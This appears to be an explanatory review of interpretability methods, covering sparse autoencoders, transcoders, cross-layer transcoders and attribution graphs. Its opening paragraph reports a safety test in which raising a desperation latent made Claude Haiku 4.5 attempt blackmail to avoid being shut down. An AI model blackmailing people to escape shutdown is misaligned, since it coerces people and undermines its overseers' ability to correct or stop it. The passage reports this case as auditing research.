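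This is a modest improvement on a very small test, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary. The researchers also applied the method to a safety test in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Among several latents related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and it was also the only one that made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail when raised. If the method holds up, an auditor could use it to choose which latents to test first, but would still need to run the steering experiments.

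### Nested dictionaries

Absorption comes from the pressure to use few latents, so training on the output doesn't remove its cause. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss to make absorption costly. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the smaller ones. Their main version had 65,536 latents and worked as follows:

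1. The encoder computes the active latents once, as usual.
2. The decoder reconstructs the activation using only the first 2,048 latents, and the loss records the squared error.
3. The decoder adds the contributions of latents 2,049 to 6,144, and the loss records the new error.
4. The same step repeats at 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.
5. Training minimises the sum of the five errors.

The first latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so they tend to learn general concepts, and later ones can add detail.

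The earlier example, in which the activation for "snake" is the sum of an S direction and a "snake" direction, shows why this discourages absorption. The activation has a squared length of 2. Suppose the S latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "snake" latent is in a larger one. If the S latent is active on "snake", the smallest dictionary reconstructs half of the squared length, leaving an error of 1. If the "snake" latent has absorbed the S direction, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and its error is 2. The full dictionary has no error in either case, so absorption raises the total error from 1 to 2.

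In Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of the number on each token. The Matryoshka SAE used one latent on average to represent each first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE used three. The Matryoshka SAE was better at isolating a concept so that researchers could remove it without affecting others. Most of its scores improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, while those of other designs often fell.

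The drawbacks were small. The SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption and similar faults come from short-sighted training goals and are not fundamental to SAEs. Their evidence supports this well for absorption of first-letter features, which is what they measured. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or levels of sparsity.

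### Choosing latents one at a time

Nesting can also distort concepts at the same level of a hierarchy. Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, made artificial activations from 11 known general concepts and nine known specific ones, with three specific concepts under each of three general ones. Ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the general concepts into the specific ones. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart, but its directions for specific concepts under the same parent pointed away from each other more than the true directions did.

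One alternative uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm for finding sparse combinations. It selects the dictionary direction that best matches the activation, subtracts the activation's component along that direction, and repeats the search on the remainder. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes the design as similar to a TopK SAE that picks its latents one at a time and has no separate encoder.

For example, the activation (3, 0.9) has dot products of 3, 2.94 and 0.9 with the dictionary directions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). A TopK encoder that used these directions and kept two latents would choose the first two, which overlap heavily. Matching pursuit also chooses (1, 0) first, but then subtracts its contribution, which leaves (0, 0.9). The dot products of this remainder with the other two directions are 0.54 and 0.9, so matching pursuit chooses (0, 1) next and reconstructs the activation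 exactly. When concepts form a hierarchy, the same procedure can subtract a general concept before selecting a more specific one.

On the artificial data, this SAE recovered both levels unless the specific concepts were very similar to each other. On four vision and vision-language models, it explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Researchers can also change that number after training, since each extra step lowers the error or leaves it unchanged. A TopK SAE, by contrast, can get worse if K differs from its training value.

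The encoder must run its steps in order, so it can't compute all the latents at once. The algorithm also never revisits a choice, so a poor early choice can make later ones worse. Costa and colleagues were not trying to build a better general-purpose SAE, and they expect the method to suit hierarchical concepts more than flat or tangled ones. Their results for language models are preliminary.

### Concepts that form curves

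Some concepts may not be single directions at any level. Researchers have found that language models can represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. An SAE can assign a separate latent to each day, but a list of seven latents doesn't show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. A wider dictionary could divide the circle more finely without revealing its shape.

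One response is to represent each concept with more than a single number. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025) gives each concept a map of values that shows where and how strongly it appears in an image. The SAE keeps only a few concepts, and then only a few locations in each one's map.

Tolooshams and colleagues tested the new SAE on images of a digit moving across a frame. An ordinary SAE used different latents as the digit moved, while the new one kept largely the same concepts and shifted their maps, even though training treated each frame independently. A moving digit traces a curve through the space of possible images, so this is an example of one concept covering many points on a curve. But they worked only with image data, where location gives the map an obvious form. It's unclear what would replace location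 for the days of the week in a language model.

### From tokens to whole turns

An ordinary SAE also ignores the order of text, because it encodes each token separately. The topic of a conversation may persist for hundreds of tokens, but many of the SAE's latents respond to particular words or grammar. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes two earlier attempts to use this order. Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAEs add a loss that encourages some latents to have similar values on neighbouring tokens. Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier text and a part that the current token adds.

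Der and colleagues object that latents for concepts often activate at scattered positions, so similarity between neighbours may be the wrong thing to encourage. Their own method is simpler. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the result:

x̄ = (1/|T|) Σₜ xₜ

Here |T| is the number of tokens in the turn. Details that vary from token to token mostly cancel out, while the topic and tone remain. There are also far fewer latents to read, because an SAE with 128 active latents gives 128 for the whole turn instead of 128 for every token.

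The SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model. In one conversation, the model wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active latents in a token-level SAE were about digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE had active latents for wrong answers to number puzzles and for confidently stated false facts.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared lists of latent descriptions with a summary of each turn's content and style for 2,000 turns. It judged the turn-averaged list more complete than the token-level one 79.7% of the time. (Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports 77%.) Sonnet was better at picking out the original turn from ten candidates when it used token-level latents (95.0% correct) than turn-averaged ones (73.9%), because specific words make a turn easier to identify.

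The result for completeness depends on the judge. Sonnet's preference for the turn-averaged SAE disappeared when Der and colleagues supplied the start of its answer, a common way to control format. In three other judging setups, the turn-averaged SAE won 68% to 84% of the time. Language models also wrote the latent descriptions and the summaries, so errors in the labels could affect every comparison. A text-similarity measure gave the same ranking, but by a small margin (0.663 to 0.617).

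Averaging discards most information about individual tokens. When Der and colleagues used the turn-averaged SAE on single tokens, its squared error was 1.8 times the activations' average squared length, which is worse than replacing the activations with zeros. They therefore trained a nested SAE, in which half of the latents reconstruct the average and the full set reconstructs each token. Its token-level error was 0.167, close to the ordinary SAE's 0.162, but Sonnet usually judged its descriptions less complete than either other SAE's.

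The average also gives every token equal weight, although models sometimes concentrate information at particular positions, such as the full stop after a sentence. A brief but important event in a long turn could therefore have little effect on the average. Turn-averaging seems best suited to finding conversations worth examining, and a token-level method can then locate the relevant passage.

### Training on one subject

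Another way to make better use of a limited dictionary is to narrow the text it has to cover. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. They aimed to reduce the error that remains when a general dictionary has no latents for rarer concepts.

Their SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs with similar numbers of active latents. A linear formula could predict less of the remaining error from the activation, which suggests that the SAEs had missed fewer concepts that an ordinary dictionary could represent. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and loss of taste, while the Gemma Scope examples included latents for the words "often" and "used".

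Unsurprisingly, an SAE trained only on medical text has an advantage on such text. O'Neill and colleagues also put all their examples into a uniform format, so some of the gain may come from more predictable text rather than from latents that capture medical concepts better. Each new subject also needs its own SAE, with new latents to label.

The choice of training text can determine whether an important concept appears among an SAE's latents. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on general text lacked latents for a chat model's refusals, while SAEs trained on chat data had them. Researchers who already know which behaviour they want to study can choose text that contains it, but in a search for unexpected behaviour, a narrow choice of text could exclude the examples that would reveal it.

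## Transcoders as models of what a layer computes

All the SAEs described so far decompose activations at a single point in the model. To explain how the model gets from one point to the next, researchers must also account for the MLPs in between. An SAE latent usually corresponds to a combination of many MLP neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect of a latent before an MLP on a latent after it varies from input to input. A researcher might find that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent in one sentence, but still not know whether Polish surnames always activate it or whether English surnames would too.

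A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP. It has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty as an SAE, but its input is the vector x that enters the MLP, and its target is the vector that leaves it:

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here TC(x) is the decoder's output and z is the list of latent values. A trained transcoder is an MLP much wider than the original, with few units active at once, and researchers can insert it into the model in the original's place. Others had suggested the idea, but *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) was the first paper to explore it in detail.

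### From one latent to another

Suppose a researcher wants to know what activates latent j in a later layer's transcoder. Before the ReLU, its value is e_j · r + b_j, where e_j is the latent's encoder vector and r is the residual stream entering that layer's MLP. The residual stream is a sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP parts, so the dot product splits into one term for each. If a transcoder replaces an earlier MLP, that MLP's term splits again, into one term for each latent. The contribution of earlier latent i is

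z_i × (d_i · e_j)

where z_i is its activation on this token and d_i is its decoder vector. Only z_i depends on the input. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so a researcher can read it from the weights without running any text.

For example, suppose the earlier latent responds to Polish surnames and has the decoder vector (1, 2, 0). The later latent has the encoder vector (0.5, 1, −1) and an offset of −3. The dot product is 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 2.5. On a token where the surname latent has a value of 2, it contributes 5. If the rest of the residual stream contributes 0.5, the later latent's value is 5 + 0.5 − 3 = 2.5. On a token where the surname latent has a value of 0.8, it contributes 2. If the rest of the stream again contributes 0.5, the total is 2 + 0.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the later latent stays inactive.

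The formula relies on several approximations. It ignores the transcoder's reconstruction error. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each MLP, and Dunefsky and colleagues approximate this normalisation as multiplication by a constant, which they measure on the given input.

Attention needs a larger simplification. The contribution of an earlier token s through an attention head is

a_s × (e_j · W_OV x_s)

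where a_s is the head's attention to that token, x_s is the token's vector, and W_OV is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies. Dunefsky and colleagues hold a_s at its observed value. They can therefore trace what information a head moved, but not why it attended to that token. Anthropic's researchers later took up this problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2025.

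Two latents can also have a large fixed dot product without interacting in practice, because a dictionary has far more latents than dimensions and many vectors overlap by accident. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary note from July 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues say this interference makes the raw connection strengths hard to interpret.

### Blind tests in GPT-2

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether they could work out what a latent does without seeing the text of any passage. They picked nine latents at random from the ninth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. They could look at activations, connections and the vocabulary tokens that most directly activate a latent.

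One latent was most strongly connected to earlier latents for semicolons on the current token, and for surnames, years and an opening bracket on previous tokens. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations, and the passages confirmed this. They counted five of the nine guesses as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. One success was the prediction that a latent would be largely uninterpretable. In one failure, they predicted that a latent would respond to biology as a field of study, but it also responded to chemistry, psychology and economics.

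Another case exposed a fault in the transcoders themselves. One latent had a value of 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, the values were 16.5 and 9.0. The transcoders weakened a grammatical distinction that is clear in the original model, so a circuit built from them would understate it.

Dunefsky and colleagues also revisited a behaviour that other researchers had traced to particular neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small favours two-digit endings above 37. In the transcoder for one MLP layer, they kept only the k latents whose activity varied most across 100 such prompts and set the rest to zero. They then did the same with that MLP's neurons. When they kept fewer than 24 units, the latents preserved more of the behaviour than the neurons did. The most important latents responded to years in a certain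 range and promoted later ones. But performance fell sharply when they added the 24th latent, which promoted all the endings about equally. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original model's performance.

In more general tests on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, transcoders matched or beat SAEs on the trade-off between L0 and prediction loss. However, Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, so the SAEs may have performed worse than they could have.

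### Adding a linear path

A transcoder with K active latents can respond to small changes in its input along at most K directions, while the MLP it imitates can respond along many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a matrix that carries the input straight to the output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

This is called a skip transcoder. The matrix W_skip models the roughly linear part of the MLP's behaviour, so the latents only have to model the rest.

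They trained SAEs and skip transcoders on the MLPs of four models, using the same data and the same number of latents for each pair. A language model labelled about 500 latents from each dictionary and then tried to tell from the labels which passages activated them, where guessing would score 50%. These are the results with 32 active latents:

| Model | Label score, SAE | Label score, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
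|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The labels of an ordinary transcoder on Pythia 160M scored 78.7%, but the transcoder increased the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did. Most of the gain in readability therefore seems to come from the new target, while the lower loss comes from the skip matrix. That matrix is always fully active and has no labels, and Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to future work. Absorption was about as common in transcoders as in SAEs, though the measurements were noisy.

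The Gemma result deserves some caution. The SAEs may have trained badly, since they explained only 17% to 22% of the variance in the Gemma MLP outputs, compared with at least 76% on Pythia 160M. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite in the same model: transcoders were strictly worse than SAEs across six layers. Better labels also don't show that a transcoder works like the MLP, since even random networks can produce latents with good label scores.

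### The right output by the wrong mechanism

An SAE describes what an activation contains. If its latents are readable and reconstruct the activation well, the description is valid even if other descriptions would also work. A transcoder is also a hypothesis about how the layer computes its output, and that hypothesis can be wrong even when the output is right. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list through different steps. A transcoder that uses a different mechanism from the layer may behave differently from it on inputs unlike those in the training data.

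Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input. The layer uses two neurons per number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Most of the numbers in each input are zero, and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer easily finds the correct solution. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The layer still handled each number separately, but the transcoder learned a new latent that responded to this input and produced the whole answer. The latents for the first three numbers shifted so that they were inactive on it.

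The sparsity penalty explains the change, because the correct solution needs three active latents on the repeated input, while the memorised solution needs only one. Latents that memorised the repeated input became more likely as either the repetition or the penalty increased.

The difference shows up when the input changes slightly. Suppose the memorising latent has the value ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds it to each of the first three outputs. On (1, 1, 1), the transcoder correctly gives (1, 1, 1). On (0.9, 1, 1), the latent's value falls to 0.9, which lowers all three outputs. The transcoder gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), while the true layer gives (0.9, 1, 1).

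The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, records exactly this. Olah therefore proposed adding a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Calculating this in full would take a lot of compute, but a researcher can estimate it with much less by comparing how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in random directions. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising latent, but the latents for the three affected numbers remained slightly inaccurate.

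It's unclear how well this would work on a language model. A transcoder can satisfy the penalty with latents that have large weights but are barely active, which change the Jacobian but contribute little else. Olah also argues that a perfect match may be undesirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian includes small effects from those other things, which a good explanation should leave out.

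Lindsey and colleagues changed the units instead. They had found that transcoders represent addition with many narrow latents, such as one for sums like 6 + 9 that end in 5. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can do the arithmetic. Their replacement for the MLP is

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) U_t V_t x

where φ is a nonlinear function that switches each unit on or off, and the product U_t V_t is a matrix that the unit applies to the input when active. At the same L0, this matched the Jacobian of an 18-layer model's MLPs substantially better than transcoders did, and the transcoders' match got worse as they grew. But L0 favours the new method, because one active matrix can do far more than one active latent. The matrices also have no fixed decoder vector, so the simple influence formula no longer applies. Another approach is to split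 the MLP's own weights into parts, which avoids training a substitute layer at all.

### Checking transcoders against neurons

Nobody knows the true units of an ordinary language model, so Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a model whose units are known. It has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active on a token can affect the output. The MLP's output is therefore always a sum of eight known vectors, which is the kind of structure an SAE assumes.

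They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third layer, giving each the correct dictionary size and K. Each true vector's closest match among the transcoder's decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder's error was also about a quarter of the SAE's. Its advantage persisted when they changed K or used BatchTopK or Matryoshka training, so it doesn't depend on the transcoder having exactly the same form as the layer. This is good evidence that predicting a layer's output from its input helps to recover sparse units when the layer has them, but it doesn't show that the MLPs of ordinary models have such units beyond their neurons.

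*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and finds that many latents are near-copies of single neurons, with encoder and decoder vectors that both closely match the same neuron's. In the later layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, these copies made up 6% of the dictionary but 58% of all activations, because they are active much more often than other latents. In the largest, they made up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of activations.

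The copies also seem to provide nearly all of the transcoders' faithfulness, at least as measured by Jacobian similarity. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The copies alone scored about the same, and the remaining latents alone scored about 0.05. In a case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the contributions of the relevant copies reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

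Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders from different random seeds. Expanding the dictionary from 32,000 to 1 million latents only increased the number that recurred in both transcoders from 9,800 to 22,000. They argue that neuron copies are the main stable structure that transcoders learn. That is convincing for the smallest dictionary, where 78% of the recurring latents were copies, but the share was only 48% in the largest. About 11,500 of its recurring latents did not match a neuron, and nobody has explained what they represent.

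If many latents copy neurons, researchers might do just as well using the neurons themselves. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons on each token and trained a linear map to correct the output. This changed the model's predictions less than a transcoder did, even though the reconstruction error was higher. The map, which they trained partly on the model's predictions, may explain much of this result, because the neurons did badly without it.

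Transcoders were clearly better than neurons at representing specific phrases. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best-matching latent responded to the phrase itself 76% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. When translating the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder combined neurons into latents that responded more selectively to the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model itself represents such combinations.

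Starting each encoder vector near a neuron's direction raised the share of latents that at least loosely matched a neuron after training from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Two transcoders can therefore imitate a layer equally well while dividing its computation very differently, and the loss is no basis for choosing between them. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend comparing any new dictionary with about 64 of the most active neurons, and focusing on latents that recur across seeds and match the original layer's computation.

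## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Each transcoder explains one MLP, so a researcher must link transcoders across every layer to trace an answer from the prompt to the output. Many of these links connect latents that represent the same information. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, and each layer rescales the stream before reading it, so information fades unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders need a new latent each time this happens. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a seven-step path made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:".

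Their alternative is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP output and for every later one:

z_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D_{1→l} z_1 + D_{2→l} z_2 + … + D_{l→l} z_l

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, E_l is that layer's encoder, and z_l lists the values of its latents. The prediction ŷ_l for the MLP's output adds up contributions from the latents of layer l and all earlier layers, and D_{k→l} is the decoder from layer k to layer l. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

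λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · zᵢ)

The sum runs over all latents, ‖Dᵢ‖ is the norm of latent i's concatenated decoder vectors, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active latent adds about λ to the loss, however large its activation.

If three consecutive layers write the Copenhagen direction with strengths 1, 2 and 4, per-layer transcoders need three active latents to reproduce this, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs one, with three decoder vectors of different lengths. Ameisen and colleagues found that, in the attribution graph for an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

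### From a prompt to a graph

Circuit tracing uses a CLT to explain why a model produced a particular token on a particular prompt. It starts with a replacement model, in which the CLT's predictions replace every MLP's output while attention runs as usual. Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models for an 18-layer research model, using up to 10 million latents. The best one predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. They tested it only on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. Errors accumulate because each layer's errors change the input to the next.

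The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, so the second step is to correct it for the chosen prompt. The researcher adds back the exact reconstruction error at every layer and token, and freezes the attention patterns and scaling factors at their values in the original model. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, so the match is not evidence that its latents describe the right mechanism.

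With those parts frozen, Dunefsky and colleagues' formula for the influence of one latent on another still applies, except that the earlier latent now has several decoder vectors to add up. For two latents on the same token, leaving attention aside, latent s contributes

A(s→t) = z_s × (Σ_l d_{s,l}) · e_t

to latent t. Here d_{s,l} is the decoder vector of s for layer l, e_t is the encoder vector of t, and the sum covers the layers from s up to the one before t. Frozen attention adds similar terms, including those that link different tokens.

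An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the likely output tokens, and one error node for each layer and token. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because the CLT cannot be used to trace where the errors come from.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the arrows' signs and scale them so that those entering each node sum to 1. If A is now the table of scaled arrows, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

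B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning an attribution graph keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine in ten nodes. On one prompt about an acronym, a looser setting left 236 nodes, the default left 55, and a stricter setting left 27.

The researcher then groups latents that play the same role into "supernodes". This is necessary because individual latents are often too specific. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all twelve. They found no automatic grouping method that was good enough, so they group latents by hand, and the simplified diagrams in their papers depend partly on judgement.

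The last step is to test the graph on the original model. The researcher suppresses a group of latents, often by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values, and checks whether other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. To avoid counting an effect twice, Ameisen and colleagues fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and let the model run normally from there. Within the fixed layers, a direct effect is almost certain to match the graph, because both come from the same decoder and encoder vectors. The indirect effects and the final output are therefore the informative results.

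### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a CLT with 30 million latents. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that the state is Texas and then find its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

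In the graph, latents for Dallas promote latents for Texas. Latents for the word "capital" promote a group labelled "say a capital", which favours the names of capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both promote a "say Austin" group, which promotes the answer. The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so both explanations seem partly right.

Lindsey and colleagues chose these groups before running any interventions. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" latents weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

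They then traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph that ran through California. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model looks up the capital from an intermediate representation of the state, since nothing in the prompt suggests Sacramento. The experiment does not show how much the two-step route and the shortcut each contribute to the usual answer. Replacing the Texas latents with those for places that aren't US states also worked, though some replacements needed larger edits.

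### How much the latents explain

Lindsey and colleagues chose this example because the method worked on it. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

One reason is the error nodes. Suppose an output gets 80% of its influence from one latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets 75% of its own influence from the prompt and 25% from another error node. Only 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node. Small gaps at each step therefore compound into a large gap over a long path. Ameisen and colleagues call the share that traces back to the prompt the replacement score. Their other measure, completeness, gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's direct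 input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) measured both scores on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. Across 100 prompts, the best CLT had a completeness of 0.902 but a replacement score of 0.617, so errors accounted for about 38% of the influence on the output. Scores depend on how many latents are active. In the same comparison, a JumpReLU CLT reconstructed the MLPs worst but had the second-best replacement score, apparently because it had more paths, with 452 active latents per token compared with 360 or fewer in the other CLTs.

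On unusual text, errors can hide everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals, which it refused. They couldn't trace what triggered the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

The graphs also leave out inactive latents, although a latent's inactivity can explain the model's output. In Haiku, for example, latents for familiar names suppress latents for being unable to answer. Lindsey and colleagues had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" to see this. The graphs also can't show a concept if the CLT has no latent for it. In about half the poems they examined, the researchers found latents for a rhyming word before the model began the line that ended with it. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the CLT may have had no latent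 for the planned word.

### Whether the model takes the same steps

A graph with no error nodes could still describe the wrong mechanism, as Olah's toy model showed for single layers. A CLT can also do this across layers, by merging two steps into one latent. Suppose a model's first layer turns "Copenhagen" into "Denmark", and its second turns "Denmark" into "Europe". A faithful CLT needs two active latents. But a single latent can read "Copenhagen" and write "Denmark" at the first layer and "Europe" at the second, which gives the same outputs with a lower sparsity penalty. If a researcher deletes "Denmark" between the layers, the real model loses "Europe", but the CLT still produces it.

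The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) design that shortens chains of repeated latents can therefore also remove real steps. In the Copenhagen example, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers in the graph from per-layer transcoders, but not in the CLT's graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful here if this reinforcement also happens in the original model.

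They tested the graphs more broadly by ablating every latent that appeared in them for 20 prompts. The influence that a graph assigned to one latent over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In a harder test, they made the same small changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged much further over subsequent layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains. Larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions but seemed slightly less faithful.

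Shabalin and Piotrowski set a higher standard, under which a replacement model should explain behaviour without error corrections and respond to changes as the original does. But training a replacement model to match the original's outputs does not necessarily produce better graphs. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, 2025) reports that fine-tuning per-layer transcoders to match GPT-2's output improved the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 but worsened the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

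They also point out that an attribution graph records only one run of the model. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Ameisen and colleagues traced "36+59=" in Haiku and found one route that estimated the size of the sum and another that found its last digit. Suppressing the latents for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. But suppressing those for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 and 6 would suggest, so this explanation is only partly right.

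### Explaining where attention looks

Because attention is frozen, an attribution graph does not explain why information moved between tokens, which is sometimes exactly what a researcher needs to know. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the original graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. Replacement scores do not reveal this gap, since they count frozen attention as explained. Zhuo and colleagues also excluded prompts whose answer had already appeared in the text, which removes simple copying of this kind.

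Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover it. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing its vector x_k, the key, with the current token's vector x_q, the query. The score is x_qᵀ W x_k, where W is a fixed matrix for that head. If an SAE has written both vectors as sums of latents, the score splits into one term for each pair:

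z_i z_j (d_iᵀ W d_j)

Here i is a latent on the current token and j is a latent on the earlier token. If their values are 2 and 3 and the fixed product in brackets is 0.4, the pair adds 2.4 to the score. The score also includes terms for the offsets and the reconstruction errors.

To use this, a researcher needs to know which heads carried the influence that a given arrow represents. Between distant layers, there are too many possible routes to check. If each layer has 16 heads, a gap of ten layers allows 17¹⁰, or about 2 trillion, combinations of using one head or none at each layer. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each arrow spans only one layer. Their method loses the main advantage of transcoders, which was that influence through the MLPs is linear.

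On the Aunt Sally prompt, the researchers found that early heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" latents in those heads' keys, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attended to "banana" if the colour fitted, and different heads did so if it didn't. The researchers had guessed that Haiku would recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question, but it did not seem to do this. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 is 23.

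This method explains a head's scores but not how those scores compete. A head may attend to one token because all the others scored low, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. Error nodes also remain a problem. In a multiple-choice question, heads attended to the right option because of its "correct answer" latents, but error nodes hid how the model had computed which answer was correct.

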